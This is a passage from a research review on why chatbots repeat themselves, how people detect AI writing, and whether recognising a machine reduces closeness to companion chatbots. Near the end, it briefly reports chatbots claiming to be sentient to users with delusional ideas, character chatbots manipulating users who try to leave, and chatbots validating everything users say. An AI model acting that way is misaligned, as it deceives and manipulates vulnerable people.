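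Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, so it may seem that a temperature of 2 would undo the damage. In the formula, it would restore the original proportions of the openings, but it would also halve the weight on quality, from *q*/*b* to *q*/2*b*. Poor answers would return along with the variety. (The match is only approximate in practice, because temperature acts on each token and the formula describes whole answers.)

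*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated bias was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. These estimates support the direction of the effect, but they cannot simply be put into the formula to predict its size. They use the average log probability per token, while *a* in the formula multiplies the log probability of the whole answer.

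The pairs were also matched only for correctness. Clear, well-organised writing may be both more typical and more helpful, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for good writing. Narrowing can also happen without any bias. If two answers are equally common in the base model and one is just 0.3 higher in quality, it becomes about 20 times as likely as the other when *b* is 0.1. Skobelev and colleagues cite mathematical research showing that ordinary rewards can concentrate a model's output in this way despite the penalty, so better raters would not guarantee a more varied chatbot.

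### Where in training the variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that much of the variety in models' answers disappears before preference tuning, which suggests that raters' preferences are not the main cause of the repetition. They studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training, and collected 16 answers to every prompt in 15 kinds of task. The family includes a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

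Both versions first go through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They then go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate model of the raters. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

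| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between Think and Instruct to the example answers used to train them. Think's came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix of sources. The comparison can't isolate the effect of those answers, because the developers built Instruct from a fine-tuned copy of Think. Versions trained with reinforcement learning but without fine-tuning or DPO kept 93% of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning alone reduced variety only slightly.

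The five-link hypothesis begins with preference tuning, but these results suggest that imitation can reduce the variety of a model's replies at least as much. The cause makes no difference to a user who reads the same reply every night, but it matters to a developer, because correcting the raters' bias would restore only the variety that preference tuning had removed.

In Olmo 3, almost all the lost variety was in meaning. The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The variety of word sequences stayed level or rose. In story writing, for example, Think's score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories were much the same in different words. The stories also improved, according to a language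 model judge, which preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Part of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Few comforting replies are wrong in the way that a program can be, so a loss of variety in emotional conversations is more likely to mean a narrower range of acceptable replies.

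*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a study of wording, also found the largest change during fine-tuning. It used 1,389 very short stories from successive training stages of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured each token's surprisal, or how hard the token was for a base model from the other family to predict. Training lowered surprisal per token by 7% to 9% in OLMo-2's stories and by 24% to 25% in Zephyr's. This is compatible with the varied phrasing in Olmo 3, because a new sentence can still be easy to predict.

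Developers now often use language models instead of people to judge answers. If training made these judges favor predictable writing, they would make the next generation of chatbots even more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that training has this effect on judges. When the judges chose the better of two stories, training raised none of their preferences for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. However, the data don't rule out an increase of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most, and the study tested only small models.

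The format of a conversation may also reduce variety. Chat software wraps every message in a template, a set of fixed markers that show the model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Yun and colleagues (2025), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that chat templates cause diversity to collapse. One possible reason is that these markers appear mostly next to typical assistant answers during training, so the model learns to associate them with that style. But templates cannot be the whole cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini used only plain headings for the prompt and response, and the trained models' stories were still more predictable. Variety also did not return when Karouzos and colleagues changed Think's format by suppressing its written reasoning.

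### Models that vary too much

Some models are more varied than people on some tasks. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small models with human survey respondents and programmers. In the surveys, three models were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely as people from the same demographic group to give matching answers, and the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, the two Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, but the two Qwen models were more varied.

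Mode collapse is therefore not inevitable, and a model can vary its answers too little in one task and too much in another. These tests used multiple-choice questions and computer code, so they do not contradict the finding that models repeat themselves more than people do when giving emotional support. They do show that variety is not always an improvement. For example, a chatbot that gave a different answer each time someone asked whether a medicine was safe would be more dangerous than a consistent one.

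### What one user sees

Most of these studies collect many independent answers to the same prompt. That is a good model of many people asking the same question, but a person who confides in a chatbot every night asks about different things, and the chatbot may have access to its earlier replies.

Matthews and Hamilton note that output that is repetitive across many users can still look unique and varied to each of them. A person who asks a Ministral model for one poem has about a 17% chance of getting "in twilight's hush" and no way to know that others got it too. Someone who asks for 20 poems has about an 87% chance of seeing the phrase at least twice, assuming the poems are independent. Repetition can therefore be a cue of artificiality for a heavy user even if a casual user never encounters it.

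Some tics are too rare for even a heavy user to see often. If people use a phrase once in a million words and a model uses it 105 times as often, the model produces it about once in 9,500 words. Someone who reads five 100-word replies a night would see it about once in 19 nights. A ratio that large may be very useful in software that detects AI text but make very little difference to someone chatting.

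Earlier messages can reduce repetition within a conversation. In *Verbalized Sampling*, separate requests for a joke about the same subject scored 30 out of 100 for variety of meaning. Repeatedly asking for another joke in the same conversation raised the score to 58, because the model could see its previous jokes and was asked for something different. A person seeking comfort rarely asks for another kind of comfort, which may be why Zhan and colleagues found so much repetition within single conversations. If she starts a new conversation every night and the service keeps no memory, the model cannot see its earlier replies to avoid repeating them.

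A user can also see repetition that would not appear in a comparison across users. A chatbot that remembers the name of a user's dog might mention the dog every evening. Other people's chatbots would talk about other things, so the conversations would appear varied overall. This repetition might even make the chatbot seem more like a friend, because it draws on something stored about the user.

### How tics change between versions

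*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), published by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human-written articles with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, several of them recent. It found nearly 13,000 words, phrases and patterns that models overused, and 65% of them were specific to one company's models.

The average strength of 11 well-known chatbot writing tics fell by 21% to 50% across the three companies' models. GPT-6 Astra used the long dash, once the most famous sign of AI writing, 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. But it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as human writers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as human writers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often.

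Druck counted about 3,700 tics in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model in the analysis, slightly more than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tics found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Across all words, Astra was slightly further from human writing than Sol, whereas Claude Opus 5 was closer to it than Claude Opus 4 was. The articles are only a rough guide to companion chat, where a model writes shorter, more personal text.

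Removing a tic can leave a model no more varied, as the three openings show. After tuning, "That sounds hard" had a probability of 66%, "What a day" 24% and "I'm sorry" 11%. If a developer bans "That sounds hard" and the other two keep their proportions, "What a day" opens 69% of replies, and the effective number of choices drops from 2.0 to 1.7. The phrase users complained about is gone, but a new tic has replaced it and is slightly more frequent. Users might take a while to recognise the new one, so the chatbot could seem fresher for a time.

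Counting how often a chatbot repeats a verbal tic also does not show whether the tic was out of place. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the "not X but Y" pattern in Mandarin, distinguishes how often models use an expression from whether it suits its context. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, makes a similar point about sentences that deny a modest description to offer a grander one, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". People also use this device, more in some kinds of writing than in others.

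Boggia counted such sentences in the writing of three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. In speeches, the models used 33.5 per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in speeches by people. The two larger models accounted for the excess, while the smallest used them about as often as people did. In informal answers to questions, which are closer to ordinary chat, the models used 1.3, compared with 8.2 for people. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

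The counting software also made many mistakes, especially on human writing. In a check on Italian text, 82% of the sentences it flagged in the models' writing were real examples, compared with only 17% in human writing. If the English version made errors at the same rates, the corrected figures for informal answers would be almost the same, at about 1.1 for the models and 1.4 for people. The models' excess in speeches would also be larger than it first appeared.

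### How well the remedies work

Developers can often suppress a particular tic easily. In Italian, Boggia found that a one-line instruction to avoid the self-correcting pattern cut its frequency by 72% in speeches and 70% in argumentative essays, bringing it close to the human level. The larger models stopped using it altogether. Having a model rewrite its own draft removed the pattern completely.

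Boggia also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model without changing the original ones. One adapter, trained by DPO on 570 pairs of sentences, raised the pattern's frequency from 60 to 69 per 10,000 words. Another, trained to imitate 797 plain sentences, reduced it from 75 to under 2. Developers can adjust the strength of such an adapter. At three-quarters strength, argumentative essays contained 12.3 examples per 10,000 words, compared with about 12 in human writing, and speeches contained none. At a quarter strength, promotional text contained 96, more than the 69 it had with the adapter off. These small trials measured only the unwanted pattern, so they cannot show whether the range of ideas changed.

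Raising the temperature affects the whole range of output, but it also lets in bad text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models and attribute this to how models rank possible next tokens. Some sensible but unusual tokens rank below nonsensical ones, so software that cuts off the bottom of the list must either discard good options or keep bad ones. The losses multiply as the text gets longer. In an idealised version of the problem, where nearly every answer has to make sense, each real choice between tokens cuts the effective share of good answers to about half or less, so ten such choices would leave about a thousandth or less.

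The model can still produce the missing variety. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the first two steps to tokens that led to acceptable text, the output scored 0.40 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filter and 0.25 for sampling without a filter. But their method requires generating possible continuations and having another model judge them, which would take a lot of computation in a live conversation.

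Another way to find that variety is to ask for several answers at once. In the method that *Verbalized Sampling* is named after, the user asks a model for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. The table compares this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five without probabilities. The automatic scores run from 0 to 100, and the human ratings from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

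| Variety of answers | One at a time | Five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The method worked, but asking for five answers produced 59% to 89% of the gain on the automatic scores. According to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), Verbalized Sampling performs about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A companion chatbot would also have to generate several replies to show one, which takes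 more time and computing power.

Several methods try to preserve variety during training instead. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting training examples, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Matthews and Hamilton judge that new training methods like these have had minimal impact so far.

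Fine-tuning on human answers had the clearest success. In the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring all four models within 10% of the human level of repetition. Training on too few examples could widen the gap with humans, and one model that began near the human level became more than twice as repetitive before it recovered. Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap on programming problems, both for models that were too uniform and for models that were too varied.

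Training a model to comfort people the way humans do is harder than training it to copy survey answers, because it must learn a range of responses and when each is suitable. Learning from human examples might also make a companion chatbot more varied but less comforting, since readers in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues found the human replies less empathic than the models'.

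## Whether recognising a machine keeps people from feeling close to it

Repetition can protect a user only if she notices it, takes it as a sign that she is talking to a machine, and therefore feels less close to the chatbot. Researchers have tested how well people tell AI writing from human writing, and which clues they use. They have also shown people identical replies under different labels to see whether believing that a partner is a machine reduces closeness. Most of these experiments involve strangers' texts or first meetings, whereas someone who confides in a chatbot every night already knows it is a machine.

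### Who can spot AI writing

People who often use chatbots for writing can become very good at recognising their output. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge nonfiction articles, half from American publications and half written by a language model from the same titles. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but mistook about half of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing. One frequent user was nearly perfect, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. The five caught 92.7% of the AI articles and misjudged about 4% of the human ones. Over the whole study they judged 300 articles, half of them written by one of three models, and their majority vote was wrong once. Nobody had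 trained them or told them which answers were right.

The frequent users relied heavily on stylistic tics. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and a lack of originality in 24%. One noticed that the same names kept turning up, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah. The inexperienced readers also looked at wording but misread it. They treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, although people make more. They were nearly as confident as the frequent users, at 4.03 against 4.39 out of 5.

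Hiding signs of machine writing fooled some experienced readers much more than others. Russell and colleagues compiled the frequent users' clues in a guidebook and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that avoided them. The five users' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that round. They mentioned vocabulary less often and found other clues, such as giving everyone a title like "Dr." or "Prof." But one of the five, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, didn't identify any of the disguised articles.

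Five people are too few to show how well frequent users do in general, and editing AI text trains people to pay attention to wording, which confiding in a chatbot may not do. Larger groups of ordinary readers do much worse. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people gave human-written and machine-written news items almost the same ratings. Professional experience may not help either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI answers to readers' mental-health questions from experts' answers. This experiment is the closest of these tests to what people ask of a supportive chatbot.

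Newer models are also harder to spot. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested 3,824 people with short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. Each story came with one human and one AI response, and participants had to pick out either the AI's or the human's. On a scale where zero means guessing, people tested against GPT-4 scored 1.36 when looking for the AI's response and 1.10 when looking for the human's. Against GPT-5 they scored 0.77 and 0.27. A score of 0.27 means choosing correctly only about 55% to 58% of the time, depending on how the scale is defined. Frequent chatbot users did better than others only when looking for GPT-5's response.

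A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy could still distinguish GPT-5's responses from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4. People had relied mainly on length to recognise GPT-4, because its responses were longer. GPT-5's responses were closer to human length, and people made only modest use of the remaining differences in punctuation and typing errors. Removing one conspicuous difference may therefore be enough to mislead most readers, even when others remain.

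Software can still easily recognise the newest models' writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked language models to judge about 36,000 documents (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

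Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise an AI's ideas without its wording, using stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. On a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as an AI's 98% of the time, while the other leading closed models did so only 30% to 80% of the time. A model's ideas can therefore remain recognisable even when every sentence has changed. The study had no human judges, so it does not show whether human readers can recognise them.

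### What judges go by in conversation

Conversation gives people other clues besides wording. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a program and decides which is the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports experiments with nearly 500 people, most of whom took part in five-minute conversations. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the character instructions and 38% without.

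*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 557 pairs of these conversations, in some of which the model played an introverted, nerdy student who knew internet culture. Judges were right 68.5% of the time when the model had no character to play and 39.9% when it had one. The detection program GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in text, did about equally well in both cases. So playing a character made the model harder for people to recognise without removing the patterns that software could detect.

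Cameron Jones, who ran the experiments with Benjamin Bergen, credits the models' success to humanlike tone, directness, humour and fallibility. These are traits of character, and a chatbot does not gain them merely by no longer repeating itself. If a developer removed every stock opening, most people might still quickly identify the chatbot as a machine. A chatbot with a convincing character might keep a few favourite phrases and still pass as a person, since people have favourite phrases too.

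How often a chatbot passes for human also depends heavily on the set-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after five minutes. In the San Diego experiments, GPT-4o had no character to play, and judges picked it over the real human only 21% of the time.

Judges often mention style when they explain their choices. In an earlier online test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that people based 35% of their decisions mainly on linguistic style and 27% on social and emotional traits. But style can mislead them. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and 36 judges, who asked whatever they liked and gave a reason after each pair of answers. In their final decisions, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three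 were undecided.

The table shows how accurately they judged using different kinds of clue. The score is the number of correct judgements minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by all judgements, including undecided ones. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score of zero is no better than chance.

| What the judge relied on | Judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a personal life | 73 | 0.14 |
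| Wording, grammar and slang | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on wording were wrong more often than right, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person and the model wrote it well. The category closest to noticing repetition was consistency with earlier answers, which judges used only nine times, too few to measure its accuracy. Most judges also asked only a handful of questions, so patterns had little time to appear.

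Experience with chatbots has helped people recognise them in some conversational tests but not in others. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds, were more accurate. In the later San Diego experiments, neither knowledge nor frequency of use had a consistent effect. Text length might explain why Russell's frequent users did so much better, since an article of several hundred words has room for many tics and a line of chat may contain none. Someone who uses a companion chatbot for months reads far more of one model's writing than any judge in these experiments did, so she could learn its habits. If she does, the rest of the five-link hypothesis depends on how recognising those habits affects her feelings.

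### What an AI label does to closeness

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues varied what people believed about a partner while keeping the partner's words the same. Their two experiments involved 492 students in Germany aged 18 to 35. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with a supposed partner of the same gender. The questions came from the Fast Friends Procedure, which psychologists use to bring strangers closer by having them share gradually more intimate information.

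Real students had written some of the partner's answers before the conversation began, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written others in the role of fictional students. After the conversation, participants showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely connected to almost merged.

In the first experiment, every participant believed that their partner was human. After questions on emotional subjects, such as a most treasured memory, those who had read the AI's answers felt closer to their partner than those who had read the human answers (4.48 against 3.85, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation). After small talk, those who had read the human answers felt closer (4.33 against 3.82), but that gap could be due to chance. The AI's emotional answers probably created more closeness because they were more revealing.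 They contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships than the human ones did, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words.

In the second experiment, all the questions were emotional, and some participants were told that their partner was an AI. Closeness averaged 3.72 under the AI label and 4.17 under the human label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This means that a random participant from the human-label group would report more closeness than one from the AI-label group about 57% of the time. Participants who knew they were reading an AI's answers still felt closer to it during the conversation, by about one point.

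The experiments support the claim that an AI label lowers closeness somewhat, whether a person or an AI wrote the answers. The article's title goes further than the data in saying that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". That claim requires the AI's advantage to be larger under the human label than under the AI label, and the test of this difference was not significant (p = 0.155).

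Kleinert and colleagues think the AI label reduces people's motivation. Participants wrote answers about 8% shorter when they believed their partner was an AI, and those who wrote more felt closer. Since the researchers did not control how much people wrote, feeling less close could also have led people to write less. The study also excluded people with mental-health problems, some of whom may be most at risk of unhealthy attachment, and it ended after one conversation.

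Other experiments find a label effect of similar size on related feelings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when the label named a human author than when it named an AI. They rated advice labelled as coming from a human working with an AI no more empathic than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

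Suspecting that an AI was involved can have a similar effect, even without an AI label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI wrote all the replies but some were labelled as human. The more strongly people believed that an AI had edited a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it. A stock phrase in a friend's comforting email could plausibly raise that suspicion and make the email less comforting. But a chatbot's user already knows that a machine wrote every word, so she has nothing to suspect.

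A well-worded reply can make people feel heard even when they know an AI wrote it. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, summarise a study in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, while believing that an AI wrote the reply made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both. They also cite an experiment in which talking about their feelings for 25 minutes helped people emotionally and psychologically, whether they believed they were talking to a person or a machine.

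Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine painful events, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and to choose whether to read a reply from a human or from ChatGPT. Participants usually chose the human, but they rated ChatGPT's replies higher than the human ones. They saw ChatGPT's replies only when they had chosen them, so those ratings may come disproportionately from people who were more open to AI, or from moments when they were. Even so, knowing that a reply comes from a machine may affect whether people seek comfort from it more than how comforted they feel by reading it.

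### When imitation puts people off

The unease people feel at something almost human, known as the uncanny valley, could also keep them from feeling close to a chatbot. *In the Shades of the Uncanny Valley* (Ciechanowski et al., 2019) compared a simple text chatbot with one that had an animated avatar. The text chatbot produced less uncanniness, less negative feeling and weaker bodily reactions. This suggests that the eeriness comes mainly from the animated face and body, and that companion services that add them could bring it back.

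Text can still put people off, but the complaints are more often about imitated feeling. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* reports that some users of a chatbot that helps people rethink stressful events disliked what they called "mimicking empathy". One said it was "not quite getting there", which resembles the near miss of the uncanny valley. Others found the chatbot kind although they could tell it was automated. Most of the negative remarks express annoyance or distrust rather than eeriness.

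If a chatbot's imitation of feeling puts people off, varying its wording could help if the stock phrases made the sympathy sound false. It would make no difference to someone who objects to any expression of sympathy by a machine, as several of these users did.

### Reminders and the laws that require them

Lawmakers have acted on the idea that knowing they are talking to a machine protects people. In February 2026, *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) reported that a New York law requires companion chatbots to tell users at least once every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The reminder must also say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law in October 2025, with a narrower focus on minors. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious,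 but does not require them to repeat the message.

The media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo, whom Higley interviewed, thinks that repeated reminders could fail or do harm. In a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, she and the public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius argue that people who feel attached to chatbots generally know that these are not human, so a reminder gives them no new information. They argue that a reminder could even increase dependence, because users who think of the chatbot as a machine that will not judge them may confide more, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder could also distress people by drawing attention to what their companion lacks.

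Interviews suggest that people can feel close to a chatbot while knowing it is a machine. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several gave their chatbots names and gendered pronouns but made clear that they knew the chatbots were artificial. One man, who had built a romantic companion, said his brain knew he was talking to a robot that did not care, but his heart rate still went up when he talked to "her".

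However, such interviews include only people who became attached despite knowing the chatbot was a machine, so they cannot show how many others that knowledge protected. Suppose 1,000 people try a companion chatbot, 200 of them would become attached if they forgot it was a machine, and remembering prevents this in half of those 200. The 100 who become attached would all truthfully say they knew it was a machine. Someone who interviewed only them would conclude that knowing makes no difference, although it had halved the number of attached users. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and in Kleinert's comparison the AI label reduced closeness slightly.

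The claim about confiding has weaker support. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because they felt no judgement. But the experiments do not show that more awareness leads to more disclosure. In Kleinert's experiments, people who believed their partner was an AI wrote less than those who believed it was human, and used the same share of personal and emotional words. People who used more of those words did not feel significantly closer to their partner. These were first meetings with strangers, though, so a reminder that the chatbot is a machine might affect someone who has confided in it for months differently.

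As for distress, the man with the romantic companion told it he knew it wasn't real but wished he could hold it. His sadness came from knowing what it was, and a reminder every three hours could make him think about that more often. Campos-Castillo also fears that some isolated users might harm themselves to "join" a chatbot in its reality. She bases this partly on the deaths of two teenagers who used chatbots and had written a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to other realities. She says it is unclear what part the chatbots or the community played, so the cases are a reason to word reminders carefully but cannot show that reminders are dangerous.

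There is also a good case for reminders. Some users don't clearly understand what a chatbot is. Vecchione and colleagues cite research on conversations between chatbots and people with delusional ideas, in which the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of messages. A reminder that the companion cannot feel contradicts those false claims. Children may need this information more than adults, which favours California's narrower focus. A reminder also interrupts the conversation, which could help a person stop even if she learns nothing from the words.

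A reminder that appears rarely can do only limited good or harm. In the diaries that Vecchione and colleagues collected, sessions lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours. Under a rule of one reminder every three hours, the reminder would not repeat in a short session, but a stock opening phrase comes with almost every reply. If small signs that a chatbot is a machine add up, an unintended one like this could have more influence than the reminder the law requires.

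### Knowing that it is a machine and feeling that it is

A stylistic tic could remind a user that she is talking to a machine while it is comforting her, even if she already knows what a chatbot is. Similarly, a microphone dipping into the shot can interrupt a viewer's absorption in a film, even though she knows throughout that the characters are actors. The legal reminder is more like a notice between scenes, because it is separate from the comforting messages.

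A chatbot's tics can also give a user reason to doubt that it understands her, which a label identifying it as a machine may not do. She can be certain that she is talking to a machine and still believe that it has understood her, but this is harder to believe when it gives her the same reply it gave about a different problem. Repeated ideas should matter more here than repeated wording, because a reply with a familiar opening can still say something specific about her situation.

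There is some evidence that people respond to social cues even when they know better. Kleinert and colleagues describe an older theory that people apply habits such as politeness to machines without thinking, because the machines talk. On that theory, telling people that they are talking to a machine changes what they believe but may not change the habit. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment that fits this theory. Twenty-two adults answered the same scripted questions from two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Most participants suspected that both were chatbots, but they wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and rated Sam as more capable of acting and feeling.

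A name and an introduction therefore made a difference even to people who mostly did not believe them. This is what we would expect if felt cues work partly independently of belief. But the sample was very small, and a participant who is only fairly sure that Sam is a bot may still write more in case he is not. The results were also inconsistent, because people rated D12 as slightly friendlier and wrote to it in more emotional language. Both chatbots followed the same script, so the experiment shows that a humanlike cue can make a chatbot more comforting even when people recognise it as a chatbot. It does not prove that a machinelike cue makes a chatbot less comforting.

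People can notice a pattern in a chatbot's behaviour and still be drawn in by it. Several of the people whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed recognised that their chatbot validated whatever they said, and one called this something she needed "to not get caught up in". Another participant had begun to turn away from character chatbot platforms after learning that some of the chatbots manipulate users who try to say goodbye. Learning about a chatbot's purpose in this way may weaken a bond more than knowing that it is artificial, which nearly every user already accepts.

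To test whether repetitive replies make people feel less close to a chatbot even when they know it is an AI, researchers would need to tell all participants that their partner is an AI and give only some of them repetitive replies. They would then ask participants what they believe about the chatbot, whether they felt it was responding to them, and how close they felt to it. If repetition lowered closeness without changing beliefs, it would have an effect beyond that of being told the partner is an AI. The replies would also need to be equally good in every other respect, since people may feel less close to a repetitive chatbot just because it is duller.

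## Experiments that made an agent's wording more or less varied

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether making a chatbot less predictable raises the risk of unhealthy attachment, but researchers have varied what an agent says in simpler settings. They have given an exercise coach fixed or varied scripts, reworded a daily questionnaire, and let a bot ask follow-up questions. They mostly measured how often people came back and how human the agent seemed, not whether anyone became attached to it.

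### An exercise coach with fixed or varied scripts

The longest of these experiments used Karen, an animated exercise coach on a computer screen. Timothy Bickmore's group at Northeastern University had learned from earlier trials that users soon tired of repeated lines. Bickmore's *Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, a set of slides on this research, lists repetitiveness as users' most frequent complaint.

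The group wanted to know whether more varied scripts would keep people coming back. Twenty-four people aged 55 to 75 wore pedometers and talked with Karen at home up to once a day, earning a dollar for each day they completed a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 10 to begin with a varied version of Karen and 14 to begin with a fixed one. After an average of 102 days, those still taking part switched to the other version for another 126 days.

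The two versions did the same job. The fixed Karen went through her topics in the same order every day and had one sentence for each situation. Whenever someone met their goal, she said, "Congratulations. Looks like mission accomplished on the exercise." For the varied Karen, the software picked at random from five orders of topics, several wordings of each line and five background pictures. One day she might chat before reviewing someone's walking, and the next day she might chat afterward.

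Participants rated the fixed version as more repetitive, so they noticed the difference. When Karen's wording varied, they were more likely to talk to her on any given day and more likely to give the top answer when she asked how much they would like to continue working with her. The second measure had little room to rise, because 74% of all answers were 5 out of 5. The gap in enthusiasm also narrowed a little over the months.

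Variety did not stop people from leaving. By the end of the first period, three people had left each group, or 30% of those who began with the varied version and 21% of those who began with the fixed one. Nobody left after the switch. The early data on Bickmore's slides had seemed to favour variety, with two withdrawals from the fixed group and none from the varied group.

Surprisingly, participants walked less with the varied Karen, although they talked to her more. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference was about 848 steps a day, but walking also declined faster with the fixed version. The 848 steps are therefore probably the difference at the start of the study, and the average difference over the whole study was smaller.

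The order in which people used the two versions may explain some of the difference in walking. More people began with the fixed version (14 against ten), and more finished with the varied one (11 against seven). People tended to walk less as the months passed, so the fixed version was used more in the early days, when people walked more. The researchers adjusted for this by assuming a steady decline. If walking in fact dropped quickly and then levelled off, the adjustment would have been too small, and the fixed version's result would have been inflated by people's early enthusiasm. Conversations also became less frequent over time, so the same imbalance would have lowered the measured use of the varied version. The finding that variety increased use is therefore more secure than the finding that it reduced walking.

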